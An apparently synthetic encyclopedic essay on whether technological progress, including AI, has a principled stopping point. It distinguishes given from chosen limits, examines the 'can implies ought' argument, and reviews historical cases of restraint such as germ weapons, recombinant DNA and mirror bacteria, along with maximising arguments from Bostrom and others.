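# Chosen limits and capability-driven development: does technological progress have a principled stopping point?

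## What it would mean to stop improving a technology

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how much smarter than people their systems may become. They wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, according to Constantin's (2026) summary of their post, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the two men justified both building more capable AI and limiting it with the same belief, that AI should empower people and leave them in control.

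Whether technological progress has a stopping point is a much older question that extends well beyond AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* uses "technology" to mean all the means that people make for practical ends, together with the ways of thinking that produce them. Philosophers began to reflect on technology around 1500, and their early views were favorable. Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1627), a literary fantasy, presented it as the way to human flourishing. Attitudes changed with another fantasy, Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that bans all machines and makes owning one, or trying to build one, a capital crime. Its people feared that machines would eventually replace humankind if anyone kept improving them.

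Some people think technology should be improved wherever possible, so that only nature or money limits it. Others think people can, and sometimes should, set a limit that they are able to cross. The two sides still disagree about whether there is any reason to stop, why to stop at one point rather than another, and who may decide.

### Given limits and chosen limits

*Capability-driven development* is development in which people treat being able to make or improve something as sufficient reason to do it. In competitive sprinting, for example, a runner who can take another hundredth of a second off her time will do so, and her coach will not ask what the improvement is for. Eventually her body stops her from getting any faster. Her top speed is a *given limit*, one that people find rather than make. Scarcity also sets given limits, and on some views so does God. When a region runs out of fuel,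 the cars stop, even though nobody there has decided that people have driven enough.

A *chosen limit* is a limit that people set on an ability they have or could acquire, and that they could exceed if they wished. For example, a driver whose car can do 180 kilometres an hour could exceed a speed limit of 100 within seconds.

A limit is chosen if the people who set it could cross it, even if the people it binds could not. A government might require a device in every engine that keeps the car from going faster than 100. The driver could not exceed that speed, but the limit would still be chosen because the government could drop the requirement. A chosen limit can also be added to a given one. If a government rations fuel during a shortage, the shortage would remain even if the rationing ended.

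It is easy to shift from one sort of limit to the other without noticing. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman wrote, "We do not know how far beyond human-level intelligence we can go", and added that people were about to find out. Taken on its own, that sentence implies that the end point is a given limit that developers will discover by reaching it, whereas the proposal he signed in November 2026 presents it as something to choose.

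### Four kinds of stopping

People who want to "stop" a technology may mean any of four things. They may want nobody ever to start developing it, or they may want one of three limits. A *ceiling* limits how capable the technology may become but leaves development unrestricted below that level. A *speed limit* restricts how fast capability may grow and has no fixed end point. A *conditional limit* lapses once developers meet stated conditions, such as proof of safety.

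Suppose a chemist finds a drug that reduces how much sleep people need. The first version cuts a typical adult's need from eight hours to seven. Later versions will cut it further, perhaps to zero, and four people object.

A union organiser expects employers to claim whatever hours the drug frees and to dismiss workers who refuse it. He thinks even one hour would set this off, so he opposes starting at all. A novelist thinks a town needs some part of the night when everyone is off duty, and that four hours would be enough. She wants a ceiling, but wouldn't object if the drug reached it by next spring. The labour minister doesn't object to sleeplessness itself, but shift patterns, school hours and night buses all assume an eight-hour night. She would limit the drug's progress to one hour a decade while the country adjusts, which would still remove the need for sleep after eighty years. A neurologist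 suspects that long use damages memory and wants no sales until a twenty-year trial has ruled this out. If it does, he would have no remaining objection to the drug, even if it replaced all eight hours of sleep.

All four sign the same petition on the day the drug appears, but their arguments do not support each other. A trial that found no harm would satisfy the neurologist but would not answer the organiser's objection, because he never claimed that the drug was unhealthy. Proof that families do well on two hours of shared night would undo the novelist's case for four hours but give the minister no reason to hurry. A good argument for slowing a technology down does not establish that there is a good argument for a ceiling on it.

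A pause that ends on a fixed date is a speed limit set temporarily to zero, while one that ends when trial results come in is a conditional limit. How much a conditional limit restrains developers depends on its conditions. If developers could never meet them, the limit amounts to never starting, and if they can meet them by declaring themselves ready, it barely restrains them.

Limits also differ in which activity they restrict. A legislature worried about the sleep drug could forbid research into the chemistry of sleep. It could instead permit the research but forbid anyone to manufacture the drug, or permit manufacture and restrict use, say to surgeons on night call. A limit on research keeps the ability from coming into existence, but it also prevents people from learning whatever else the research would have taught them, perhaps a cure for insomnia. Restricting only use sacrifices far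 less knowledge, but the ability still exists, and a later government can quickly abandon the limit.

### The three parts of a principled limit

A *principled limit* is a chosen limit backed by a reason for stopping, a reason for stopping at that point, and an authority entitled to set it.

A limit can have one part and lack another. In the road example, fast crashes kill more people than slow ones, which is a reason to have some limit but not a reason to set it at 100, since it also favours 90 over 100 and 80 over 90. To defend 100, the road engineers need another reason, for instance that a driver at that speed can just stop within the distance she can see around the bends. A parliament that chose 100 because it is a round number would have a reason for stopping and the authority to act on it, but no reason for that particular figure. A resident who measures the bends, works out the right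 figure and puts up his own sign has both reasons but no authority.

OpenAI's statements show the same gaps. The November 2026 proposal gives human control as the reason for stopping but, as Constantin points out, neither sets the first limit nor names anyone who would check that laboratories keep to it. In an older statement, *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI went further on authority, saying that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but it admitted that it did not know how to design a mechanism for this.

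Economists sometimes use "principled" more narrowly. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), for example, presents a mathematical model in which society learns about a technology both by developing it further and by waiting. Developing is risky because society cannot reverse the technology afterwards, while waiting delays the benefits, which matters because people are impatient. In the model, speed limits that adapt over time still work when the regulator does not know how the developing firm learns or what it prefers. No other rule with that robustness is also time-consistent, meaning that the regulator will still want to keep to it later. This is a serious answer to why there should be a limit and how tight it should be, but it assumes that a regulator is already in place and does not address who is entitled to be that regulator.

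### Terms from AI

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text and computer code. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable of these at a given time. The term is relative, so a rule about frontier models covers different systems every year. A ban on frontier models could not serve as a ceiling either, because the most capable models that remained would become the new frontier models.

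Training a model means running a vast number of arithmetic operations that adjust it to fit data. The total number of these operations is the model's *training compute*, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the training compute of top models grew about 1.5 billion times in fourteen years. Many proposals limit training compute because outsiders can in principle count it. In practice, a cap would slow progress rather than stop it, because better data and better algorithms would continue to raise capability under the cap, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

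Running a finished model, called inference, corresponds to use. The plan in *The Closing Window* (2026) restricts research that would raise general-purpose capability, caps training, and lets people keep running existing systems, on the ground that these are not catastrophically dangerous. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) explains that if someone has already trained a dangerous system, a limit on training comes too late, and governments would have to restrict inference.

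Some people want nobody to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans in practically every intellectual field. *The Problem* (2024), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Because the prediction covers only this decade, it supports waiting but not a permanent ban. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, proposes a conditional limit. It calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that development can proceed safely and controllably, so even a perfectly safe superintelligence would remain banned if most people disliked it.

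*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems building more capable successors, which then do the same. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reported that this had started to happen across the industry and that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer of that year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants to limit the speed of this development. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This is consistent with wanting to slow it, and is roughly the position the labour minister took on the sleep drug.

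*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend. The software developer Reece (2025) quotes OpenAI's version of the goal, which is that people can "express their intent clearly" and supervise AI systems effectively, even once those systems surpass human abilities. Alignment matters here because many conditional limits have it as their condition, though they may call it something else. Meeting that condition would not satisfy everyone, and Reece responded to the passage by saying that there are some things people should not attempt.

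Authors do not use the names of the four kinds consistently. The "ceiling" in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) is a maximum on the danger a laboratory may create in any month. A laboratory that reaches it slows down just enough to stay at the maximum and moves the freed computing power into safety research. Here that would count as a speed limit, because the rule does not limit how capable AI may finally become. OpenAI's "evolving limits" are harder to classify. They sound like a ceiling, but they are conditional because they loosen as safety methods improve. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considers a limit of that sort only a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

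### The two views at their strongest

The case for capability-driven development begins with the people waiting for the next improvement. Amodei, who wants to slow AI down, illustrates the harm of delay with his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later. Every limit on research risks causing a similar loss, and the victims are hard to see because they never learn what they missed. Nobody can identify the last worthwhile improvement in advance. A generation that stopped when it thought it had enough would have given up all later improvements, most of which it could not have imagined. People discover a technology's uses and flaws largely by building it, and they have usually fixed a bad machine by building a better one. Altman calls scientific progress the biggest driver of progress overall. If he is right, anyone who proposes stopping should have to justify it, and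 natural limits will end progress soon enough anyway.

Defenders of chosen limits argue that being able to build a machine is not a reason to build it, since the machine may not make anybody's life better. People who improve whatever they can let technical possibility determine their choices. On this view, which Cornelius Castoriadis and Ivan Illich developed, a society shows that it is free by holding back from something it could do. Defenders also argue that trial and error works well only as long as the people who made a mistake are still around and in a position to correct it. If nobody can withdraw a technology, people may learn of a mistake too late to fix it. A limit can also preserve most of a technology's benefits. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute statement can welcome AI tools that bring health and prosperity and still refuse superintelligence, much as a town can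 have cars and a speed limit. Defenders of limits think a developer about to take an irreversible step must justify it to everyone else.

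## The claim that whatever can be made will be made

Arguing over where to set a limit has little point if nobody can keep to it. Many people believe nobody can, because someone will eventually build any machine that is possible, whatever everyone else decides. Others believe people ought to build whatever they can. Writers call both claims the *technological imperative*, and they are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence. The first is a prediction, so a useful technology that people could have built but never did would count against it. No number of such examples could refute the second, because people often fail to do what they should.

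Someone can accept either claim and reject the other. A bishop may expect somebody to clone a human being one day but think it would be wicked. An engineer may think every country ought to run on nuclear power while expecting that most won't.

### From "can" to "ought"

Moral philosophers commonly hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. In the late 1960s Hasan Ozbekhan, a Turkish-American planning theorist, reversed the phrase in the title of an essay, *The Triumph of Technology: "'Can' implies 'Ought'"*. Ozbekhan objected that planners had come to treat a project's feasibility as a reason to go ahead, when it only showed that the project was an option. As a result, he thought, they never decided what sort of future they wanted. Writers usually credit the predictive version, that what can be made will be made, to Dennis Gabor, the physicist who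 invented holography. Gabor also disliked the tendency, and wanted inventors to aim at a better life instead of at more and bigger machines.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul explained how such a tendency could sustain itself. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he used "technique" to mean any method rationally developed for the greatest efficiency, including personnel management and athletic training as well as machinery. Ellul argued that once people can measure which of two methods is more efficient, they no longer really choose between them, because the measurement determines which one they use. Each new technique also causes problems that people solve with further techniques, and provides parts that they can combine into new ones. Technique can therefore grow without a plan or the work of geniuses. In Ellul's account, moral objections carry no weight because efficiency is the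 only test. He quoted the French politician Jacques Soustelle's remark about the atomic bomb, "Since it was possible, it was necessary."

Ellul allowed that people could resist, though he is often read as saying that nobody can. Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, notes that Ellul told his American readers that events would go as he described if people did not pull themselves together and assert themselves. Ellul later built an ethics on that possibility of refusal. A weak point in his account is that a method is efficient only relative to some purpose. A faster train is better for a passenger going to Lyon and worse for a villager beside the track who wants to sleep. People can use figures to settle the choice only after they have agreed on what to measure.

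Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, gave the technological imperative a more limited meaning that involves no mysterious force. A technology works only if people rearrange its surroundings to suit it. A car requires roads, fuel and mechanics, and each of those has requirements of its own. Winner observes that there was no shortage of hearts until surgeons could transplant them, after which hospitals needed donors. People who choose a technology must also supply whatever it requires, and they seldom know the full list at the start, which Winner compares to having a child. He adds that once people depend on a technology, they feel morally bound to meet its requirements, so in a country that runs on electricity, anyone who opposes building enough power stations looks malicious or mad.

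Winner's imperative applies only after people have adopted a technology, so it does not imply that they will build every possible device. It does suggest that the timing of a limit matters a great deal. A town loses very little by refusing its first car, but it can hardly refuse cars once it has moved its shops and schools to the ring road.

### Why the inference fails

The Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto published an argument against "can implies ought" in 1990. *Assessing Value-Laden Technology* (Niiniluoto, 2024) restates it and describes the kind of statement that applied research produces, which the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright called a *technical norm*. A technical norm has the form "If you want A, and believe you are in situation B, you ought to do X."

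Suppose engineers show, by measuring costs, that a port with high wages ought to install automatic cranes if it wants to load ships more cheaply. They can show this without caring about cheap loading themselves. Whether a particular port ought to install the cranes also depends on whether its owners want cheaper loading more than they want whatever the cranes would displace, and no fact about cranes can settle that. Owners who mainly want to keep four hundred dockers in work can accept everything the engineers have found and still not buy the cranes.

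Niiniluoto concludes that technical commands are always conditional on some value, so people can always choose to disobey them. "Can implies ought" is invalid because knowing that something is possible never supplies that value. He thinks the commands seem unconditional because the value premise usually goes unstated. For example, a manager can say "we have to automate" without adding "if we want to keep our market share" because everyone at the meeting wants to keep it.

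A defender of capability-driven development can make the inference valid by adding a broad enough value premise, such as that every increase in human abilities is good, but would then need to defend that premise. Niiniluoto thinks that new tools enlarge people's freedom to act, and that this may be good or bad.

A harder difficulty is that people may lose too much by refusing a technology. If every other port installs the cranes, the owners who refused may lose their customers, and the dockers will lose their jobs anyway. Niiniluoto accepts that technology has coercive power over people and calls a naive belief in free choice an illusion. His argument therefore refutes the supposed duty to build but not the prediction that whatever can be made will be made, because people may do what they have no obligation to do.

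Believing the prediction may also help make it true. *When means become ends* argues that people who think technology determines their choices stop taking responsibility for them, and then produce and adopt new technology without assessing it. For example, a laboratory director who is sure a rival will run a dangerous experiment anyway has an excuse to run it first.

### Bostrom's conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more careful version of the prediction in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), which he called the *technological completion conjecture*. Unless efforts to develop science and technology effectively cease, the conjecture goes, people will obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them.

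This claim is much weaker than Gabor's slogan. It concerns capabilities, so it can be true even if people never build a particular machine, as long as another one does the same job. It leaves out trivial abilities. It also sets no date, so a delay of three hundred years would be consistent with it.

Bostrom's proviso covers a world in which research has more or less stopped, perhaps after a catastrophe, but not one that continues to do research while permanently leaving out one important capability. A single such omission would refute the conjecture, and a permanent ceiling on a technology would require one. Historical evidence cannot show that anyone has achieved this, because no abstention has lasted forever. It can test a shorter-term version of the prediction, which people rely on when they dismiss a limit on the grounds that somebody would build the technology within a few years anyway.

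### Five cases

By the late 1960s the United States had developed anthrax and other biological agents for use in war. President Nixon ended the offensive programme in November 1969, and the army then destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids member states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but it provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly behind a civilian front called Biopreparat, until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat, and the government admitted to the programme only in 1992. The American renunciation has lasted 57 years, but the treaty failed for more than fifteen years to restrain the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors.

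**Recombinant DNA.** By 1973 biologists could splice a gene from one organism into a bacterium, which would then copy it. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Nobody is known to have broken the pause, which lasted about seven months. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with guidelines that required stricter containment for riskier work. According to the think tank ORF Middle East, these guidelines influenced the rules of the US National Institutes of Health and the biosafety levels that laboratories use worldwide. In 1977 a San Francisco laboratory broke the institutes' rules by using a carrier molecule before officials had certified it. The institutes began relaxing the rules in 1979, as the feared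 accidents did not happen, and by 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria. Berg's group had wanted a conditional limit, and it ended much as they intended.

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA, which can alter the resulting child and that child's descendants. It became practical after 2012, when biologists developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting genes. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that using it to start a pregnancy would be irresponsible until it was safe and society broadly agreed. In 2018 the Shenzhen scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. Many scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

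He had broken the limit within three years, but his announcement did not set off a rush to copy him. Grace (2022) remarks in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, although it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. The limit may not last. In 2025 the American company Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

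**The American supersonic airliner.** In 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to paying most of the cost of developing a supersonic airliner. Boeing won the contract with a design for nearly three times the speed of sound. Campaigners objected to sonic booms, airport noise and the expense. Congress cut off the money in March 1971, and Boeing then gave up the project. Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over American land. No American supersonic airliner has entered service in the 55 years since Congress voted, although building one has always been legal. Britain and France flew passengers on Concorde from 1976 to 2003. American restraint is also weakening. The company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025, and that June President Trump ordered the agency to lift its ban.

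**Mirror bacteria.** Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but all known life uses only one form of each main type. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that immune systems might fail to fight it properly, and that the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might not recognise it. It could then spread through people, crops and wildlife with little to stop it. Scientists raised the danger as early as 1992, but the European Union, the United States and China later funded work towards mirror life, some of it as late as 2019.

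In December 2024, 38 researchers in nine countries published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*. They judged that the ability to make them was at least a decade away, according to the JCVI, an American genomics institute. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that some of the researchers had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. Several of them wrote in Think Global Health that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. They also thought that scientists' self-restraint would not be enough, because a determined person could build it once the technology existed.

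Others have since taken up the warning. According to the news site ECOticias, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund attempts to make mirror organisms. In February 2026 the World Health Organization published questions and answers on the subject. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) summarises them as saying that researchers should keep exploring useful mirror molecules but draw clear red lines around organisms that can reproduce.

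It is harder to decide where to stop the work that leads up to a mirror organism. Mirror versions of proteins last longer in the body and could make good drugs, and other biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch for different reasons. Someone could later combine the two lines of research. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board found that laboratories had already made several of the basic parts, including enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government action. It expects regulation of the enabling technologies to need more discussion.

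Ireland reported in July 2026 that no research group was known to be trying to build a mirror organism. In November, Glickstein (2026) estimated in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to create one in ten to thirty years, and described the policy discussion as still emerging. So far scientists have given up a goal that none of them could yet reach, so the limit will not face a real test until someone is able to build a mirror organism.

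### Did anyone want these technologies?

Five cases could easily be exceptions, and several people have looked for more. Grace lists technologies that she thinks have substantial economic value but that people have developed or adopted far more slowly than they could have, out of concern for safety or ethics. Her list includes nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. The ban is evidence against the prediction, but it is a poor argument for restraint.

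AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, collects what it calls resisted technological temptations. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as situations in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what people gave up in the three cases that the group has investigated:

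| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, meaning deliberate cooling of the climate | Global organisations and large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 |

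A sceptic will reply that such lists consist mostly of technologies that nobody much wanted. An air force shows no restraint when it gives up a nuclear-powered bomber because it needs too much heavy shielding. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa raises a related doubt about the group's own cases. The world stood to benefit greatly, but the people who made the decisions might have received little of that benefit. When nuclear power replaces coal, everyone who breathes the air benefits, but the power company cannot charge them for it. Earlier vaccines would have saved many lives, but Korzekwa is not sure that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more from them. He cannot tell whether the decision-makers stood to gain closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and considers this the biggest reason to doubt the group's conclusion.

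In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that restraint is common and that people underestimate how often it has happened. In his view, they remember the weapons that were built and the treaties that failed more than the designs that were abandoned. Once a state has given something up, he says, observers tend to assume that it could never have worked. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint, many of which still need analysis. He notes that states abandoned most of the roughly thirty nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. He concedes that cost or doubts about feasibility decided some of his cases, and finds genuine concern about risks, treaties or public opinion in only a few.

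Not every case on his longer list is clear evidence that people chose to limit a technology. The list includes early American electric cars, which Maas says declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. But the batteries of the time were heavy and gave a short range, which would have put off touring drivers whether or not they saw petrol cars as more masculine. Delay by itself is also weak evidence of choice. Nobody was resisting penicillin, but, as Grace points out, nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though Alexander Fleming had noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria.

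We can test the sceptic's objection by checking whether other well-informed people wanted the same thing. The American government's advisers doubted that germ weapons added much to a nuclear arsenal. But the Soviet government, which also had nuclear weapons, spent heavily on germ weapons, so they can't have been obviously worthless. The supersonic airliner supports the sceptic better. Only fourteen Concordes entered airline service, and the British and French governments never recovered their development costs. Mirror bacteria also seem fairly easy to give up, because chemists can pursue mirror drugs without building a living cell. Heritable editing fits the objection less well, since some parents would surely pay for healthier children, though many couples at risk of passing on a disease can already have their embryos screened instead.

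Biologists resumed work on recombinant DNA, which was plainly valuable, after seven months. The longer abstentions mostly involve technologies whose benefits were doubtful or went largely to people other than those deciding. The restraint was real, but it is weak evidence that people would hold back for decades from something that would make them rich or powerful.

### Delay and permanent abstention

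The prediction that whatever can be made will soon be made is false. People have left feasible technologies alone for decades, and one breach did not always lead to others. Nobody has shown whether people can abstain permanently.

Whether an abstention can last depends on how the risk of a breach changes over time. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody crosses a limit, the chance that it survives fifty years is 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. Over a century it is 37 per cent, and if the yearly risk never changes, someone will almost certainly cross the limit eventually. Bostrom's conjecture looks plausible on that assumption. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every decade, perhaps because the ban becomes an accepted custom, the chance that nobody ever crosses the limit is about 82 per cent.

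Reducing the risk in that way is difficult because ordinary scientific progress raises it. The United Nations board expects continued progress to make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so a wider range of people might attempt it. A limit on such a technology has to grow stronger just to keep the risk constant. Korzekwa, however, found that when regulators and protesters kept companies from building nuclear plants, the companies also lost the practice that would have made later plants cheaper. A limit on use can therefore slow development, at least where people learn mainly by building.

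How much a breach matters depends on the technology. He Jiankui's experiment exposed three children to unknown risks, but the limit continued to protect others. The same level of compliance would be useless against mirror bacteria, because a single escaped strain could spread on its own. Korzekwa similarly argues that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, but a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a limit on AI that worked as well as the restrictions on nuclear power would still be inadequate.

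## The moral case for improving whatever can be improved

Many defenders of capability-driven development do state the value premise that Niiniluoto found missing from "can implies ought". Their argument has four steps:

1. An improvement relieves suffering or adds something good to people's lives.
2. A good that people could have had, but went without, is a real loss.
3. No amount of good is enough, so more is always better.
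4. Anyone who could improve something and doesn't therefore needs a justification.

Suppose an eye surgeon can give a blind man enough sight to walk down the street. If she also has a lens that would let him read, she needs a reason to withhold it. If next year's lens would let him read a number plate from twice as far away as anyone can now, she still needs a reason, because none of the argument's four steps mentions normal eyesight. She may well have one, since the new lens might damage the retina or cost as much as forty ordinary operations. Those operations would be the lens's *opportunity cost*, the economists' term for the best alternative that a choice rules out. Under the argument, doing nothing has an opportunity cost too.

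### The duty to enhance

The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents who can choose among embryos should pick the child they expect to have the best life. He thought others could try to persuade parents to do this but should not force them. In a 2005 essay he compared two couples. The first couple's child has a brilliant mind but needs a cheap dietary supplement to keep it. The parents don't bother to provide it, and the child's mind becomes average. The second couple's child has an average mind that the same supplement would make brilliant, but these parents don't bother to provide it either. Savulescu concluded that if the first couple did wrong, so did the second. His comparison resembles the reversal test of Bostrom and Toby Ord, in which people who oppose both raising and lowering a trait must explain why its present level is best.

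John Harris, a British bioethicist, argued in *Enhancing Evolution* (2007) that the distinction between curing people and enhancing them has no moral importance. A vaccine gives healthy people an immunity they didn't have, and few people think doctors should wait and treat the measles instead. Harris defined an enhancement as a change that does people good. Under that definition, the duty to enhance is hard to deny, but people can still disagree about whether a particular change is an enhancement.

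Some changes help one person only if others go without them. If all parents made their children ten centimetres taller, no child would gain an advantage and all of them would need longer beds. Savulescu and Harris can answer that good health and a good memory are useful even when everybody has them. A critic can also argue that the two couples did not do equal wrong, since the first child lost something he had while the second never had it. Most people think stealing a hundred dollars is worse than failing to give it. But the second couple had a duty to look after their child and could have helped him at almost no cost, so it is hard to excuse them completely. The case is less convincing as a model for duties to strangers, or for improvements that are expensive or dangerous.

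### Who has to prove what

Max More, a philosopher who led a transhumanist group called the Extropy Institute, applied similar reasoning to public policy. He was responding to the *precautionary principle*. In one well-known version of it, governments should act against a threatened harm before science has fully established the cause, and the people behind the new activity bear the burden of proof. More's *The Proactionary Principle* instead puts that burden on those who want restrictions, and requires them to count the benefits that a restriction would prevent. He thinks that if earlier generations had applied the precautionary principle widely, people would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. Econlib (2007) traces his whole discussion to opportunity cost, and The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly's blog, similarly warns that leaving things as they are can have hidden downsides.

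More would consider a proportionate limit if the harm were both probable and severe. He also ranks certain threats above uncertain ones, immediate above distant, and irreversible above temporary. These rankings conflict in the hardest cases, such as a technology with a small chance of killing everyone, which poses an uncertain but irreversible threat. More would choose the measure with the highest expected value, but that requires probabilities people often don't have.

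Without those probabilities, the burden of proof can decide the outcome, and it doesn't fall equally on everyone. Holbrook and Briggle (2013) observe in *Knowing and acting* that delay serves people who fear for their water, while others would rather act first and fix problems along the way.

Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, went much further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and that preventing an AI that could have saved people is "a form of murder". He listed existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas he considers enemies. But failing to save people isn't always murder, even when the loss is real. Few people would call a man a murderer for buying a yacht instead of mosquito nets that would have saved lives.

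Andreessen's manifesto honoured the founders of *effective accelerationism*, an online movement begun in 2022. The best known of them, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos. The founders argued that matter tends to organise itself into systems that capture more and more energy, that life and markets continue this process, and that people should help it along. But a physical tendency doesn't give anyone a reason to assist it. The founders also said they had no special loyalty to biological life. By that standard, replacing human beings could count as an improvement, which is very different from Savulescu's concern for a child's future.

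### When maximising favours waiting

Someone who wants as much good as possible need not want it as fast as possible. Bostrom (2003) began *Astronomical Waste* by estimating how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars, and that each could support ten billion people. Each second of delay in settling it would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10^29 if computers could run human minds.

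Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although these figures seem to make speed the top priority. An *existential risk* is a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out or permanently lose most of its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for a billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total. Raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of the total, which is ten million times as much. Someone trying to maximise the total should therefore accept a delay of up to ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

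The delay has to reduce the risk, however. If other dangers had a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, waiting ten years would add about one percentage point of risk instead of removing one. Bostrom (2003) used this kind of reasoning in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to argue for building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He feared that advanced nanotechnology might arrive first. People would then have to survive both technologies in turn, whereas a superintelligence that came first could protect them from nanotechnology.

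Neither paper supports a permanent ceiling. A ceiling that kept people from ever settling the galaxies would lose nearly everything Bostrom wanted to protect. At most, his argument supports a limit that ends once further waiting would no longer make the future safer.

The calculation also stretches the idea that a forgone good is a real loss. The second couple's child exists and is worse off than he could have been, but the trillions of people whom a delay keeps from existing are not there to be worse off. Anyone who thinks a loss must be a loss to somebody can reject the calculation, however large its numbers.

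### The sum for people now alive

Bostrom recognised in 2003 that faster progress would matter more to someone who wanted to benefit existing people, who might otherwise die of old age before the benefits arrived. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how much more, counting only people now alive (a *person-affecting* approach). He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could cure most of what kills them.

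His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence at once with never launching it. Suppose people have r years left on average, a successful launch would give them L years, and the chance that it kills everyone is p. Launching gives each person an expected (1 − p) × L years, which is more than r as long as

p < 1 − r/L.

Bostrom assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and another 1,400 if it is launched successfully. The second figure is roughly how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Under these assumptions, launching superintelligence increases life expectancy if the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent. If a successful launch added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

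But people can also launch superintelligence later, after more work on safety. In a second model, people keep dying during the delay, but waiting also saves lives because the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year. The table gives some of the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
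| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

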